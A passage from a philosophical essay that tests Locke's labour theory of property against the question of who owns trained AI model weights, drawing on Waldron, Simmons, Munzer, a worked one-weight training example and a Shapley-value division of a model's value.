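But the argument depends on the literal claim. Premise 4 protects the field only because the field is supposed to contain some of the woman's labour. If the defender saves premise 3 by treating "mixed" as a figure of speech, premise 4 has nothing to apply to.

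The metaphor can also be apt where nobody acquires any property. We might agree that a mason put twenty years of his life into a cathedral, or that a nurse put her heart into a hospital, but neither of them owns the building as a result. Locke would not say that they did, because they worked on things that belonged to others. That answer comes from the rule that people can appropriate only what is unowned or common, not from the metaphor, which fits a hired mason as well as it fits a settler on empty land.

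Anyone who uses the metaphor therefore has to explain what it literally means and why that should give one person the right to exclude everybody else. Simmons, for instance, thinks that labourers bring things within their purposes, while van der Vossen appeals partly to the value that labour produces. A man who spends a week making an ugly, useless chair has carried out a purpose but added no value, so we cannot tell from the metaphor alone whether he is entitled to the chair.

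Hume did give a literal account. He says that by altering a thing, a person enters into a relation with it, and that property is also a relation between a person and a thing. People like to add new relations to old ones that resemble them. He imagines a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over three bottles of wine, a Rhenish, a Burgundy and a port. An umpire who wanted to seem impartial would naturally give each man the wine of his own country. Similarly, people who need a rule about who gets what find it natural to give a field to the person who cleared it.

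Waldron can explain the hunter's claim to a hare without supposing that anything passes from the hunter into it. A hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion would think it unjust if somebody else rushed in and seized it, but a man reaching for an apple has no such complaint if someone quicker picks it first. The hare, unlike the apple, is still only because the hunter chased it, and that creates a strong relation between them.

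This is coherent, and it gives labour a real part in deciding who owns things, but it will not satisfy Locke, who wanted a right that one person could acquire without waiting for the others. The Frenchman has no right to the Burgundy before the umpire awards it, and on Hume's view nobody has property in anything until people have adopted a convention of leaving one another's possessions alone. Hume's relation explains why people choosing a rule would tend to pick the labourer, but not why they must respect her claim if they have chosen no rule.

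### What the objection leaves standing

Waldron's two worries defeat one argument for ownership, but the woman could still own the field. She might own it because her neighbours agreed that whoever cleared land should keep it, because a legislature said so, or because she bought it. People own many things they have never worked on, so the absence of labour from a thing hardly shows that it has no owner.

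Labour may also matter morally without being mixed into a thing. Nozick rejected the language of mixing but kept the idea that people own themselves and their labour, and he built a theory of property on just acquisition and voluntary transfer. Munzer (1991), in *The Acquisition of Property Rights*, does not defend mixing either. He argues that people can come to deserve property by working, and finds little appeal in the idea that one person is generally entitled to benefit from another's efforts. A stranger who waits until August and then harvests the woman's wheat has treated her badly, and one can say so without claiming that her labour is in the soil. That does not settle how much she should get in return. For Munzer, desert is only one of three principles, and the other two, utility and equality, limit what it can justify.

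Waldron's further objection does threaten some of these restated arguments. Later in *The Right to Private Property*, he questions whether a person can, by acting alone, give everyone else a duty to keep off a resource. As Munzer reports it, the sort of principle he has in mind is that if one person does a certain thing to a resource, all others must refrain from using it. Such a principle could oblige millions of people to leave something alone even at the risk of their own survival. Replacing "mixes labour with it" with "improves it" or "deserves it" would not answer the objection, because the duty would still fall on people who had no say.

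Munzer replies that nobody need accept such a principle without conditions. It could require that enough remain for others, or allow anyone in desperate need to take what he needs to live. He complains that Waldron's formula leaves out such conditions, although Waldron allows elsewhere that a principle of acquisition could be heavily qualified. Waldron may leave them out partly because, unlike most readers, he does not think Locke meant "enough, and as good" as a restriction on what a labourer may acquire. Munzer's reply succeeds against the claim that every labour principle endangers other people's lives. But he agrees that the conditions cannot be gimmicks added to avoid embarrassing cases, and admits that someone still has to work out which conditions belong in the principle.

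## Is anyone's labour in the weights?

Waldron's cook had two ingredients, an egg and some batter, and an act that combined them, while the woman in the field had only the soil and her digging. Training resembles the cook's case in that a long computation combines two things, random numbers and training data. But if anything in training corresponds to the egg, it is the data, which other people made. The developer's work is still the act of combining, not an ingredient.

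Even the data are not quite an ingredient, since training does not use up a novel the way a cook uses up an egg. Elmahjub (2025) explains in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that these models do not store their training data in a simple, retrievable way. They hold statistical relationships, such as which words tend to follow which. The models can sometimes reproduce a passage almost word for word, which matters in the copyright cases. Training computes weights from data much as a pollster computes an average from people's answers, without the people becoming part of the average.

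The developer's staff also work on the weights indirectly. The woman put her spade into the soil herself, but engineers hardly ever set a weight by hand, because the training software does that. Anyone who thinks the engineers' labour is in the weights has to explain what passed from them into the file and is still there.

### Effort, energy and effects

The effort of developing a model can't be in its weights. Suppose one team spends a year on failed experiments before it finds good settings for its training run, and another team guesses the same settings on its first morning. If both then run the same code on the same data, with the same random starting numbers and on machines that round in the same way, they will get identical files. If effort stayed in the weights, the first team's file would contain more of it. A thief can also make an exact copy in an hour of weights that a thousand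 people took a year to produce. If their effort were in the original, it would presumably be in the copy too, although nobody had done another year's work.

The developer's labour isn't in the weights as energy either. Training uses a great deal of electricity, but nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. A disk takes about as much energy to store random numbers as to store trained ones. In any case, the energy came from a power station, and the developer bought it.

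The effects of the work are much more promising. The model produced gibberish before training and can now answer questions because of what the developer's staff did. If they had chosen other data or stopped a week earlier, the weights would be different. Furrows are a cruder trace of work, since rain blurs them and one farmer's look much like another's. In the simplest kind of training, each final weight is the sum of its random starting value and every adjustment the software made to it. The developer could therefore say that the weights record their training, and that the adjustments are in them as surely as the egg is in the batter. Van der Vossen (2021) explains Locke's basic idea as being that our possessions "represent our own labor", which seems to fit weights better than acorns.

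This is a good argument that training has lasting effects, but a lasting effect of an activity is not the activity. A ship's log may describe every day of a voyage, but someone who copies the log has not taken any of the voyage. The adjustments in the sum are numbers that the software calculated and added. Any labour here was in arranging for the software to do this, and it was over when the run ended. Van der Vossen himself rejects the literal reading of Locke, because labour is "something we do".

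The developer could reply that it should earn something for producing such a useful effect. Perhaps it should, but that argument rests on what people deserve for useful work, and it would be equally strong if none of the developer's labour remained in the weights.

### A model with one number

A real model has too many weights to follow, but a model with one weight shows the same thing. Its equation is y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the weight, which starts at 0. It is trained on two examples, one with input 1 and correct answer 2, and the other with input 2 and correct answer 3.

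For each example, the software calculates the loss, which is half the square of the error. If the right answer is t, the loss is ½(wx − t)². The slope of the loss, which is how quickly it changes as w changes, is (wx − t)x. The software multiplies the slope by the step size, which the developer has set to 0.1 here, and subtracts the result from w.

On the first example, the model outputs 0 when it should output 2. The slope is −2, so w rises from 0 to 0.2. On the second example, the model outputs 0.4 when it should output 3. The error is −2.6 and the slope is twice that, −5.2, so w rises by 0.52 to 0.72.

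If the second answer is 5 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, w ends at 1.12. If the data stay the same but the developer doubles the step size to 0.2, w ends at 1.28. The last row of the table shows the result of making both changes.

| Step size | Second answer | w after the first example | Final w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
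| 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.08 |

The weight depends on both the data and the developer's choices, and we can't use the table to work out how much of it came from each. Changing the answer from 3 to 5 adds 0.40 to the weight when the step size is 0.1 and 0.80 when it is 0.2. If we credited that increase to whoever supplied the answer, the size of their share would depend on the step size, which the developer chose.

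The algebra shows why. If the step size is s and the two answers are a and b, the final weight is sa + 2sb − 4s²a. Every term multiplies an answer by the step size. If the step size is zero, w stays at 0 whatever the data are, and if both answers are zero, w stays at 0 whatever the step size is. Asking which part of 0.72 belongs to the developer is like asking which part of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. (Dividing the *value* of a model between the people who contributed to it is a separate problem, and people may be able to agree on a rule for that.)

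The number is also a poor record of how it was produced. A single example with input 1 and answer 7.2 would have taken w to 0.72 in one step, and somebody could also have typed in "0.72". Billions of weights hold far more information than one, and an investigator might learn a good deal from them about how a model was trained. But that would only make them a better record of the training, and would not show that they contain anyone's labour.

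Elmahjub argues that labour cannot justify copyright in a model's output, because chance in these systems breaks the causal chain between a person's intention and the result. The one-number model involves no chance, and anyone can trace 0.72 fully back to two examples and a step size, but there is still no labour in it. So the mixing argument would fail for weights even if the causal chain from the engineers to the file were unbroken.

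### The turfs my servant has cut

Even if Waldron is wrong and labour does get into the weights, it is still unclear whose labour it would be. The developer is normally a company, while Locke's first premise, self-ownership, is about human beings. Any work a company does is work that somebody or something does for it.

The end of Locke's section 28 could help here. He imagines a common where he and others have rights, and lists three things that become his property there: "the Grass my Horse has bit", the turfs his servant has cut, and the ore he has dug. He says that "the labour that was mine" made all three his, though he did only the digging himself.

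If the turfs in Locke's example belonged to the servant who cut them, the weights would belong to the engineers, in shares that would be hard to work out. But if the servant's labour counts as the master's, the turfs are the master's as soon as they are cut. An AI company could likewise claim its engineers' labour as its own. It would then own the weights as soon as training produced them, and an engineer who resigned would take no share with her. This title is firmer than one that depends on each engineer later signing over her share.

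The obvious reason for treating the servant's labour as the master's is that the servant agreed to it in return for wages. The master bought the right to tell the servant what to cut, and the servant's promise to leave him the turfs. He can't have bought a quantity of cutting and put it in the turfs. The agreement settles the matter between master and servant, but the neighbours made no promise, so the master's claim against them still depends on the labour being in the turfs.

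Quiggin (2015), in *Locke's road to serfdom*, gives the passage a more sinister reading. He asks why farm labourers have mostly been landless if farm work creates a title to land, and answers that under slavery and serfdom the people who owned the labourers acquired the property. He also points to the constitution for the Carolinas, which he attributes to Locke. It proposed a hereditary class of "leetmen", tied to particular places and bound to work for aristocratic landowners.

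Quiggin's objection still has some force when the worker is a well-paid engineer, who is not much like a serf and can leave, because it doesn't depend entirely on coercion. Locke's argument is attractive because it seems to protect people who work from people who want to live off them. Once one person's labour can count as another's, the argument no longer guarantees that the people who did the work will own anything.

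Annotators are an awkward case because Locke takes a broad view of who has worked on a thing. In section 43 he says the labour in a loaf includes that of the ploughman, the baker, and the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. If they all worked on the bread, annotators certainly worked on the weights. But Locke is explaining there why bread is worth more than acorns, and he doesn't suggest that the miner owns part of the loaf. Presumably the miner sold the iron, and the annotator was likewise paid.

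The annotator's judgements, however, enter the training as data. Suppose a paid annotator supplied the 3 in the one-number example. If she had written 5, the weight would have ended at 1.12, as it would if an unpaid author had written 5 on a website. If only labour in the result matters, the two people should be treated alike. But the annotator, unlike the author, agreed to work for the developer. The developer can therefore call her labour, but not the author's, "mine" in the way that Locke claimed his servant's.

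### The grass my horse has bit

The horse is harder to explain than the servant, because it agreed to nothing and receives no wages. Locke can claim the grass it eats only because he owns the horse, and no human being need have touched the grass. That is closer to accession, as with Hume's cow and calf, than to mixing labour.

One possible reply is that the owner is labouring, not the horse. Vaughn (1980), in *John Locke's Theory of Property*, describes labour in Locke's sense as "a creative and purposeful act". Chewing grass hardly fits that description, so the labour would have to be the owner's, perhaps in leading the horse to the common.

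That would preserve the principle that people acquire things by their own labour, but it would let them acquire a great deal with very little labour. A man who opens a gate for a hundred horses gets a hundred times as much grass as he would by opening it for one. Locke thought that labour kept property modest, because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all" (section 36). This is true of a man with a spade, but less true of a man with a hundred horses and hardly true at all of a company with a hundred thousand chips.

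Training resembles the grazing of Locke's horse more than the digging. Engineers prepare, start and watch over the run, but the chips do the arithmetic. A developer that owns its chips can claim what they produce, as Locke claims the grass his horse has bitten. Many developers, however, rent their chips, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Going by Locke's example alone, SpaceX would have some claim to any weights computed on its machines, which is presumably not what either company intends. A rental contract can settle ownership between them, as wages do between master and servant, but it does not show that anybody laboured on the weights.

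### When machines write the code

A developer's reply that people wrote the training software, even if machines ran it, is now much less true than it was until recently. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November 2026 the share had reached 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). For Google, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives a share of 75% for April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and adds that engineers had to approve the code.

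These percentages measure code, not labour. Anthropic's engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, and a person may think for a week before asking for ten lines. But Claude has also taken over much of the work besides writing code. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text, access to the machines and little else. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when this would normally have taken two or three days.

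Anthropic set its agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined running time and with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but it shows that there may be little of the work left for people to do.

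This doesn't defeat the developer's claim by itself, because Locke required little labour. If picking up an acorn is enough, choosing a research problem and checking the answer should be enough too. It is harder to account for the rest of the work. Suppose Claude writes most of the code used to train its successor, and the company wants to count this work as its own. If Claude is like Locke's servant, someone would have to show that Claude owned its labour and agreed to sell it. It seems more natural for the company to treat Claude like Locke's horse and claim the work because it owns Claude.

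But whether the company owns Claude is what is in dispute. If it owns the new weights because it owned the model that helped make them, it must already have had a title to that older model, and perhaps to one before that. The chain ends with the first Claude, which Anthropic built between 2021 and 2023, when people there still wrote the code themselves. The company's title to every later model would depend on whether those people's labour gave it a title to the first set of weights, and Waldron's objection applies to them just as it does to the woman with her spade. A good title to the first weights could pass down the chain, but more generations of automated work would not create one.

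### Labour and capital

Anthropic observes that writing code and running experiments now take "almost nothing in human time", although they still require computing. A developer that has spent heavily on computing may feel that it must own the weights.

Money spent on chips is capital, however, and capital enters Locke's argument differently from labour. He starts from people's right to their own bodies, and nobody has that kind of right to a data centre. A company owns one because it bought it, perhaps with investors' money. If two developers do the same work and one pays twice as much for the same computing, the one that pays more has spent more capital but has not laboured more.

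The developer might answer that capital is only labour in another form. People designed the chips, dug the ore and built the power stations, and Locke counts the making of the plough among the labour behind a loaf. That is true, but it was those people's labour, and most of them sold what they made before the training began. Even if their labour passed through the chips into the weights, it did not become the developer's own activity, and the developer can claim it only by having paid for it.

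Paying for the chips may be a good reason to own them, but it justifies owning the weights only under a further rule that whoever supplies the equipment owns what it makes. Locke's argument from self-ownership does not provide that rule, and most people do not accept it in general. If a farmer hires a plough and uses it on common land, the plough's owner is entitled to the hire charge but has no claim to the field.

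## Does the argument work if labouring means making or carrying out a purpose?

Most of Locke's recent defenders no longer try to show that a farmer's labour is literally in the field. Simmons (2012), in *Makers' Rights*, reports that recent interpreters have tried to defend Locke's position better than he did. They look for a relation between a person and a thing that doesn't require anything to pass from one to the other. For instance, a farmer can have plans for a field, and a potter can have made a pot, although neither the plan nor the making is part of the thing itself.

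### Labour as carrying out a plan

In a 1992 book, Simmons favours thinking of labour as bringing external objects into line with our plans and intentions. On this view, the woman who cleared and sowed the common ground made the field part of her plan to have bread in the autumn.

The rest of the argument is about freedom. According to Peterson (2008) in *Lockean Property and Literary Works*, Simmons relies on a right of self-mastery, which includes self-ownership but is broader. People are entitled to run their own lives by making plans and carrying them out, as long as they harm nobody. Almost all plans involve more than the planner's own body, so someone who takes the woman's field in July stops her from running her life, much as he would by locking her in her house until the harvest was over.

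This account answers Waldron's first worry, because a plan can involve a field without being in it. It also partly answers his second, because it explains what is wrong with taking the field. The man who dropped his sandwich into the cement had no plans for the cement, so a stranger who takes the block doesn't interfere with anything he was doing. The account also explains the hunter's case, because the hare is part of his plan for dinner long before he touches it.

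The new premise is that the right to run one's own life covers the external things one is using. That is plausible, but people's plans depend on many things they do not own. Suppose a man spends the winter measuring the same patch of common and drawing an orchard on paper, then finds in spring that the woman has dug up the land. She has defeated his plan. Simmons can reply that the man had not begun to carry it out. There is a good practical reason to require that he begin, since nobody can respect a claim that exists only in a neighbour's head. But then having a plan is not enough to create the right, and the argument also needs a rule about how far someone must carry out a plan before others have to respect it.

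It is also unclear how extensive a right the woman gets. *Private Land Ownership and Its Limitations* (Benditt, 2015) discusses the suggestion that labouring on unowned land creates only a usufruct, a right to use the land for as long as one goes on using it, with no power to sell it or leave it to anyone. That right would be enough for her to have bread in the autumn. She might say that she also plans to leave the field to her nephew, but if planning to have a power were enough to have it, people could enlarge their rights just by wanting more.

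### What copying interferes with

A developer plans to answer customers' questions with its weights, train them further and perhaps use the model to help build the next one. If somebody deletes the only copy, or secretly alters it so that the model gives wrong answers, those plans fail. Simmons's argument explains why both acts wrong the developer, and it would do so even if AI agents had done nearly all the work, because the plans would still be the developer's. This is an advantage over the mixing argument, which gets weaker as people do less of the work.

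If a stranger copies the weights, the developer can still do whatever it planned to do with them, whereas a stranger who harvests the woman's wheat leaves her with none.

Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* applies the same reasoning to inventions and creative works in general. The essay reads Locke as forbidding interference with other people's labour, so that anyone may use a thing when this does not get in the labourer's way. With land and food it nearly always does get in the way. With non-rival things it need not, and the essay concludes that Locke's argument supports no natural right to stop people from copying them. (Its author suspects that there are good practical reasons for the law to create such rights.)

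The developer will reply that it planned to sell access to the model, and that copying ruins that plan. The essay questions this. Its author enjoys one neighbour's garden and the smell of another's barbecue, and would be startled if either demanded payment on the ground that enjoying these things for free interfered with licensing them. Peterson finds the same central issue in a dispute with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks that a writer can make full use of a work without excluding anyone. That is true if using a work means reading it, thinking about it and learning from it, but not if it includes living on the income, which is the use developers mostly have in mind.

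But a plan to be the only seller depends on what other people do. A baker may borrow money and build ovens expecting to be the only baker in the village. If a second baker arrives, the plan fails, but nobody has wronged the first baker. To show that the copier is worse than the second baker, the developer would first have to show that the copier had no right to use the weights, which is what the appeal to the plan was supposed to prove. The developer could reply that the second baker at least built his own ovens, while the copier relied on somebody else's work. That complaint is fair, but it is about what people deserve and no longer depends on interference.

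C4SIF's *Gamrot, Labor as the Basis for Intellectual Property Rights* (2026), a page on a site that opposes intellectual property, summarises an argument by Bryan Cwik, a philosopher who defends it, and Wojciech Gamrot's reply. Cwik holds that without patents and copyrights, inventors and artists have less control than manual workers over what happens to the fruits of their labour. Gamrot answers that if the aim is to give people as much control as possible over their own productive capacities, abolishing intellectual property would achieve it better than enforcing it. That might be true of weights, since a ban on copying them gives one company a say over what thousands of strangers may compute on their own machines.

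Copying does defeat one kind of plan. A developer may have withheld a model because it could help people make weapons, and a single leak would ruin that plan. This is a strong reason for preventing the copying, but it would be just as strong if another company had trained the model, or if nobody claimed to own it. It might even be a reason to stop the developer from using the model.

The argument from purposes therefore seems to protect the developer's copy of the weights and its work with that copy, but not the same weights elsewhere. Christmas (2019) reaches a similar result for natural resources in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism*, arguing that Lockeans who start from a claim against interference will sometimes arrive at private ownership but often at some form of commons. A commons in weights might let anyone who has a copy run it, and forbid tampering with anyone else's.

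### The right of a maker

James Tully (1980) and Gopal Sreenivasan (1995) instead find a maker's right in Locke, which gives potters and other human makers the kind of right over what they make that God has over the people he made. Peterson describes this account as narrower than Simmons's, because it depends on the intellectual activity of making something and not on purposeful activity in general. He adds that the argument works whether or not God exists, because the claim is about makers in general.

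Nothing has to be mixed with the clay, so Waldron's first worry does not arise. His second worry is harder to answer. The argument needs the premise that makers own what they make, which is already close to the conclusion. The example of God gives that premise only limited support, because God, as Locke understood him, also made the material, while human makers start with something they did not make. If a man carves a face into a living oak on common land, he has made the face but not the oak. It takes a further argument to show that he should own the oak too and that his neighbours must do without its acorns.

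Weights are a better case than the oak because the random numbers the developer started with were worthless, anybody can generate more, and using them, unlike using acorns, leaves no less for others. If human makers ever own what they make, a developer that trained only on unowned texts seems a fairly good candidate for owning its weights.

Locke may not have thought that people own things because they made them. Simmons finds no convincing evidence in Locke's writings that he gave human beings this maker's right. Tully and Sreenivasan do find it there, but they take it to be much weaker than a developer would like. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, a survey of the rival readings, says that Tully's Locke allows property rights only as strong as society chooses to grant, and that Sreenivasan's allows greatly limited and egalitarian ones.

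### Did the developer know what it was making?

Dominiak (2023), in *Mixing Labor, Taking Possession, and Libertarianism*, sets out an old objection, which he traces to Filmer and to the modern philosopher Hillel Steiner. If people own the fruits of their labour, and children are the fruits of their parents' labour, then parents own their children. So nobody starts out owning themselves, although Locke's argument starts from the premise that everybody does.

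Defenders of the maker's right can answer that parents do not make their children in the relevant sense. Peterson quotes Sreenivasan's test, which is whether the maker knows what the thing is "in the sense of knowing its real essence". Locke's "real essence" is the inner constitution that a thing's other properties depend on. In a clock this is presumably the arrangement of the wheels and springs, which a clockmaker understands. Parents begin the process that produces a child, but they mostly do not understand that process.

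A developer looks uncomfortably like a parent here. Its staff can print out every weight, but nobody chose the weights one by one. Even in the model with a single weight, nobody chose 0.72. When a model has billions of weights, researchers can explain only part of how they together produce an answer, and they have to study the finished model much as doctors study a body.

The developer's best answer is that makers need not foresee every detail. A potter chooses the clay, the glaze and the heat of the kiln, but the fire determines where the glaze runs and cracks, and nobody thinks the pot is any less hers. A rose breeder crosses two plants and keeps the best seedling without choosing any of its genes. Peterson notes that Sreenivasan's test does not require complete understanding either. The developer chose the structure of the network, the data and the kind of error that training would reduce,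 then tested the results and discarded the failed runs. It probably had as much control over the weights as the potter has over her glaze.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that nobody picked the individual numbers. The potter is a better example than the breeder, because a breeder usually owns the new rose through owning the parent plants, which is accession rather than making. The breeder example also raises the problem of parents again. If choosing a cross and keeping the best seedling makes somebody a maker, parents who choose among embryos may be makers too. It would be sensible to add an exception that nobody can own a person, but the whole theory was modelled on God's ownership of persons, and the exception would leave much less need for a test of what makers know.

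### How many makers, and of what?

Many people contribute to a set of weights, but if makers must know what they are making, the developer can argue that the data contributors are not among the makers. Jane Austen knew what a novel was but had no conception of a language model, so on this view she made *Pride and Prejudice* but no part of the weights, just as a quarryman does not make the statue carved from his stone. Contributors could object that the quarryman did not supply the statue's face, whereas the model's patterns of words came from their sentences.

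The same requirement also raises a problem within the company. One team may choose the data, another design the network and a third keep the chips running, and perhaps none of them could describe the whole. *Locke for the Masses*, a short piece about projects such as Wikipedia, observes that works built from many small contributions fit awkwardly into Locke's framework, which is about individuals. The requirement may be harder for the company's teams to meet, because Wikipedia's contributors at least know they are writing an encyclopaedia.

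A developer can say that its engineers made the weights together and signed over their shares to it. That seems fair while the engineers are doing the designing. As AI agents take over the experiments, the engineers may know little more about the design than what they asked for. They would then be in the position of someone who commissions a portrait, and we don't say that person painted it.

A further question is what exactly the makers made. C4SIF's *Wojciech Gamrot on Type Creation and Ownership* (2022) reproduces a summary in which Gamrot distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, such as the printed copies. He observes that people derive property rights in types from the beliefs that creators are entitled to what they create and that they create types as well as tokens. The file on the developer's disk is one token, and a stranger's copy is another. To object to the stranger's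 copy, the developer must also have made the type, which is the sequence of numbers.

Even if the argument worked when labouring means making or carrying out a purpose, it would give a developer only a right against copying, not an exclusive right to the pattern itself. Peterson considers two writers who independently produce exactly the same work. Each made it, so each has a maker's right, and the first cannot stop the second from using it. For a developer, a right against copying is nearly as good as an exclusive right, because nobody else is going to arrive at the same billions of numbers by accident. It is much less useful against distillation. A rival that trains a network on Claude's answers has designed the network, chosen the data and run the training, and it ends up with different weights. If making weights gives a right to them, the rival has as good a claim to its weights as Anthropic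 has to Claude's.

### Labour or possession?

Some libertarians think that Locke's emphasis on labour was a mistake. Stephan Kinsella, whom Dominiak quotes at length, argues that labour is an action, that nobody can own an action, and that a thing belongs to whoever occupies it first. Dominiak once preferred first possession too. The economist Walter Block criticised him for it, and Dominiak's paper concedes that Block was right.

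The two rules usually favour the same person, but Dominiak describes an 1805 New York case, *Pierson v. Post*, in which they did not. Post's hounds had worn down a fox, and Pierson took it. The court gave the fox to Pierson, because pursuit alone creates no property. A dissenting judge asked who would keep a pack of hounds on those terms. He mentioned with approval a compromise under which a hunter who used large dogs would get the animal, while one who used only beagles would lose it to whoever caught it. Both sides assumed that possession decided the case and disagreed about what counted as possession. If labour had been the test, Post would have had a better case.

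Dominiak's main objection is that a person can possess a thing while having very little connection to it. A person who has worked on a thing has at least done something to it. The nineteenth-century jurist Savigny defined possession as being able to deal with a thing and to keep others from dealing with it, and concluded that a person could take possession of land by looking at it, even from ten miles away. Block asks whether somebody who put a fence around Russia would own all of it.

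That may be a good reason to prefer labour to possession, but it does not answer Waldron. Dominiak argues against Kinsella that labour is part of the body turned into energy, and that people own other things they cannot touch, such as a right to somebody's performance of a contract. This helps to show that people can own their labour, but not that the labour stays in the field, since most of the energy leaves as heat. On the second worry, Dominiak repeats Mack's point that whoever takes the field also takes the labour, and adds that people keep their title to their labour until they voluntarily give it up. But Nozick could keep his title to every molecule of tomato juice and still not own the sea. Dominiak leaves aside whether anyone can appropriate unowned things at all, because he is only comparing two ways of doing it.

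Peter Jaworski attempts a fuller defence. *The Metaphysics of Locke's Labour View* answers Waldron's first worry, that the argument is incoherent. It also addresses his second by asking why labour, and the relations it creates with objects, should matter morally. The new premises are metaphysical and, by Jaworski's own account, strange. He then raises further objections that he considers more serious because they cannot be reconciled with the labour view. So even a developer that accepted these premises, and believed that its engineers' labour was somehow still in the file, would not have a complete argument for owning it.

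The choice between labour and possession as the basis of property matters a good deal for weights. Savigny's definition fits secret weights fairly well, because the developer possesses them as long as it can keep others out. After a leak it no longer can, and whoever holds a copy possesses that copy. Kinsella would be content with this result. He rejects the labour theory partly because he thinks it encourages people to believe in intellectual property. The developer would be better off with the labour theory, provided that labour can give it a right to the pattern of the weights as well as to the disk that stores them.

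Labour might instead have a more modest role. Benditt reports van der Vossen's view that a theory of property must both justify having owners at all and determine who owns what, and that acts of appropriation do only the second. In *Lockeans against labor mixing*, Kogelmann (2021) doubts that mixing labour is the right way even to determine who owns what, because it does not serve the purpose for which Lockeans want property. If van der Vossen is right, training might show that Claude's weights belong to Anthropic and not to Google, but only once somebody had justified letting anyone exclude others from them.

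On Dominiak's view, if a sculptor carves a block of marble in the honest but mistaken belief that its owner hired him, he acquires a claim to the statue, because he never agreed to give his labour away. Many libertarians reject this consequence, but Dominiak accepts it. He then considers a man who makes the same mistake and smashes the marble. This man has spent just as much energy and has not given it away either, but it would be odd if he acquired a claim to the rubble. Dominiak suggests that unproductive or destructive effort may not count as labour-mixing. This avoids the odd result, but the sculptor then differs from the other man in having made the marble more valuable, not in the energy he spent.

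## Does the argument work if labour earns ownership by adding value?

Dominiak's sculptor made the marble more valuable, and some defenders of Locke think his argument was always about adding value. If so, work earns ownership of a field or a file by making it more useful, whether or not any labour can be found inside it. This version should appeal to developers, because training turns a file of random numbers that nobody would pay for into a model that many people pay to use.

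### Locke's figures

Locke estimates how much labour adds. In section 37 he says that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land produces ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying waste, and then that the true figure is nearer a hundred. In section 40 he thinks it "a very modest Computation" to credit labour with nine-tenths of the useful products of the earth, and for most of them he raises the share to ninety-nine hundredths. In section 43 he goes higher still. An English acre that bears twenty bushels of wheat benefits mankind by £5 a year. An American acre of the same natural quality, as its inhabitants use it, may not yield a penny's worth, and he is sure that it does not yield a thousandth as much. (A penny was one part in 1,200 of £5.)

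Locke needs these guesses to answer the objection that it may seem strange for one person's work to outweigh everybody else's right to the common land. He replies that the land was worth almost nothing before the work.

Locke compares worked land with unworked land and credits labour with the whole difference. By this method, labour supplies 999 parts in a thousand of the harvest, because the acre yields almost no wheat without the ploughman. But land would then supply all thousand parts, because the ploughman produces no wheat without the acre. So Locke's figures show that land is not much use without labour, but they do not show how much of the harvest is due to the labourer. The ploughman would also have to share the 999 parts with the miner, the woodcutter and everyone else whose work Locke counts in a loaf.

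### Labour as the creation of value

The legal scholar Adam Mossoff puts value at the centre of Locke's theory in Law & Liberty's *Why Intellectual Property Rights?* He reads "mixing labor" as a metaphor for productive work, meaning work that creates what people need for a flourishing life. By "value" he means usefulness rather than price, and he quotes Locke's remark that the value of things "depends only on their usefulness to the Life of Man".

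Thinking counts as productive work on this reading. Somebody had to invent the plough, the mill and the oven before anyone could bake Locke's loaf, and Locke speaks approvingly of "Inventions and arts" in section 44. Mossoff concludes that property protects the values people create, not only physical objects, so a book or an invention can be property as readily as a field. He thinks critics who tie property to scarcity wrongly start by taking useful things for granted, without asking where they come from.

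Waldron's first worry does not arise here, since making a thing useful does not require putting anything into it. Mossoff's version would also give developers what they most want, a right that extends to copies. But it does not answer the second worry, because it does not explain why creating value should give the creator the thing that has the value. A surgeon who saves a pianist's hand creates a great deal of value and is owed her fee, but she does not own the hand or a share of the concerts. The Law & Liberty essay about the neighbour's garden, a reply to Mossoff, makes a similar point. It accepts that Locke admired labour, but argues that admiring intellectual labour does not justify intellectual property without a further argument.

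Mossoff has some evidence that Locke would have approved. In a 1695 paper on the law of printing, Locke asked Parliament to secure "the author's property in his copy" and suggested a term of 50 or 70 years. This precedent is awkward for a developer, though, because a right that expires is much weaker than a farmer's title to a field. And Locke wanted to protect authors, so a developer that relied on his paper would have to admit that the novelists in its training data had also created value, and had done so first.

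### Dividing a joint product

Suppose adding value does earn something. The developer and the data contributors both added value, so we need to know how much each added. In the one-weight model, nobody could say which part of the number came from the data. But a model's value might be easier to divide than its weights.

Suppose a developer and a collection of data each produce nothing alone, but together produce a model worth 100. The developer can claim that it added 100, because there was nothing before it went to work and 100 afterwards. The people who contributed the data can make the same claim about their data. Both claims can't be right, because they add up to 200 and the model is worth only 100.

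In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total that several parties produce together. His method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each party the average amount by which the total rises when it is added. With only two parties, the developer and the data, there are two orders. In each order the first party adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each party's average is 50.

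Now suppose somebody releases a free collection of texts that the developer could use to build a model worth 60. With the contributors' better data, the model is still worth 100. A developer that arrives first now adds 60, and the data then add only 40.

| Order of arrival | Developer adds | Data add |
|---|---|---|
| No free data: developer first | 0 | 100 |
| No free data: data first | 100 | 0 |
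| **Average** | **50** | **50** |
| Free data available: developer first | 60 | 40 |
| Free data available: data first | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **80** | **20** |

The contributors' share has fallen from 50 to 20, although they wrote the same texts with the same effort. The developer has gained 30 without doing any more work.

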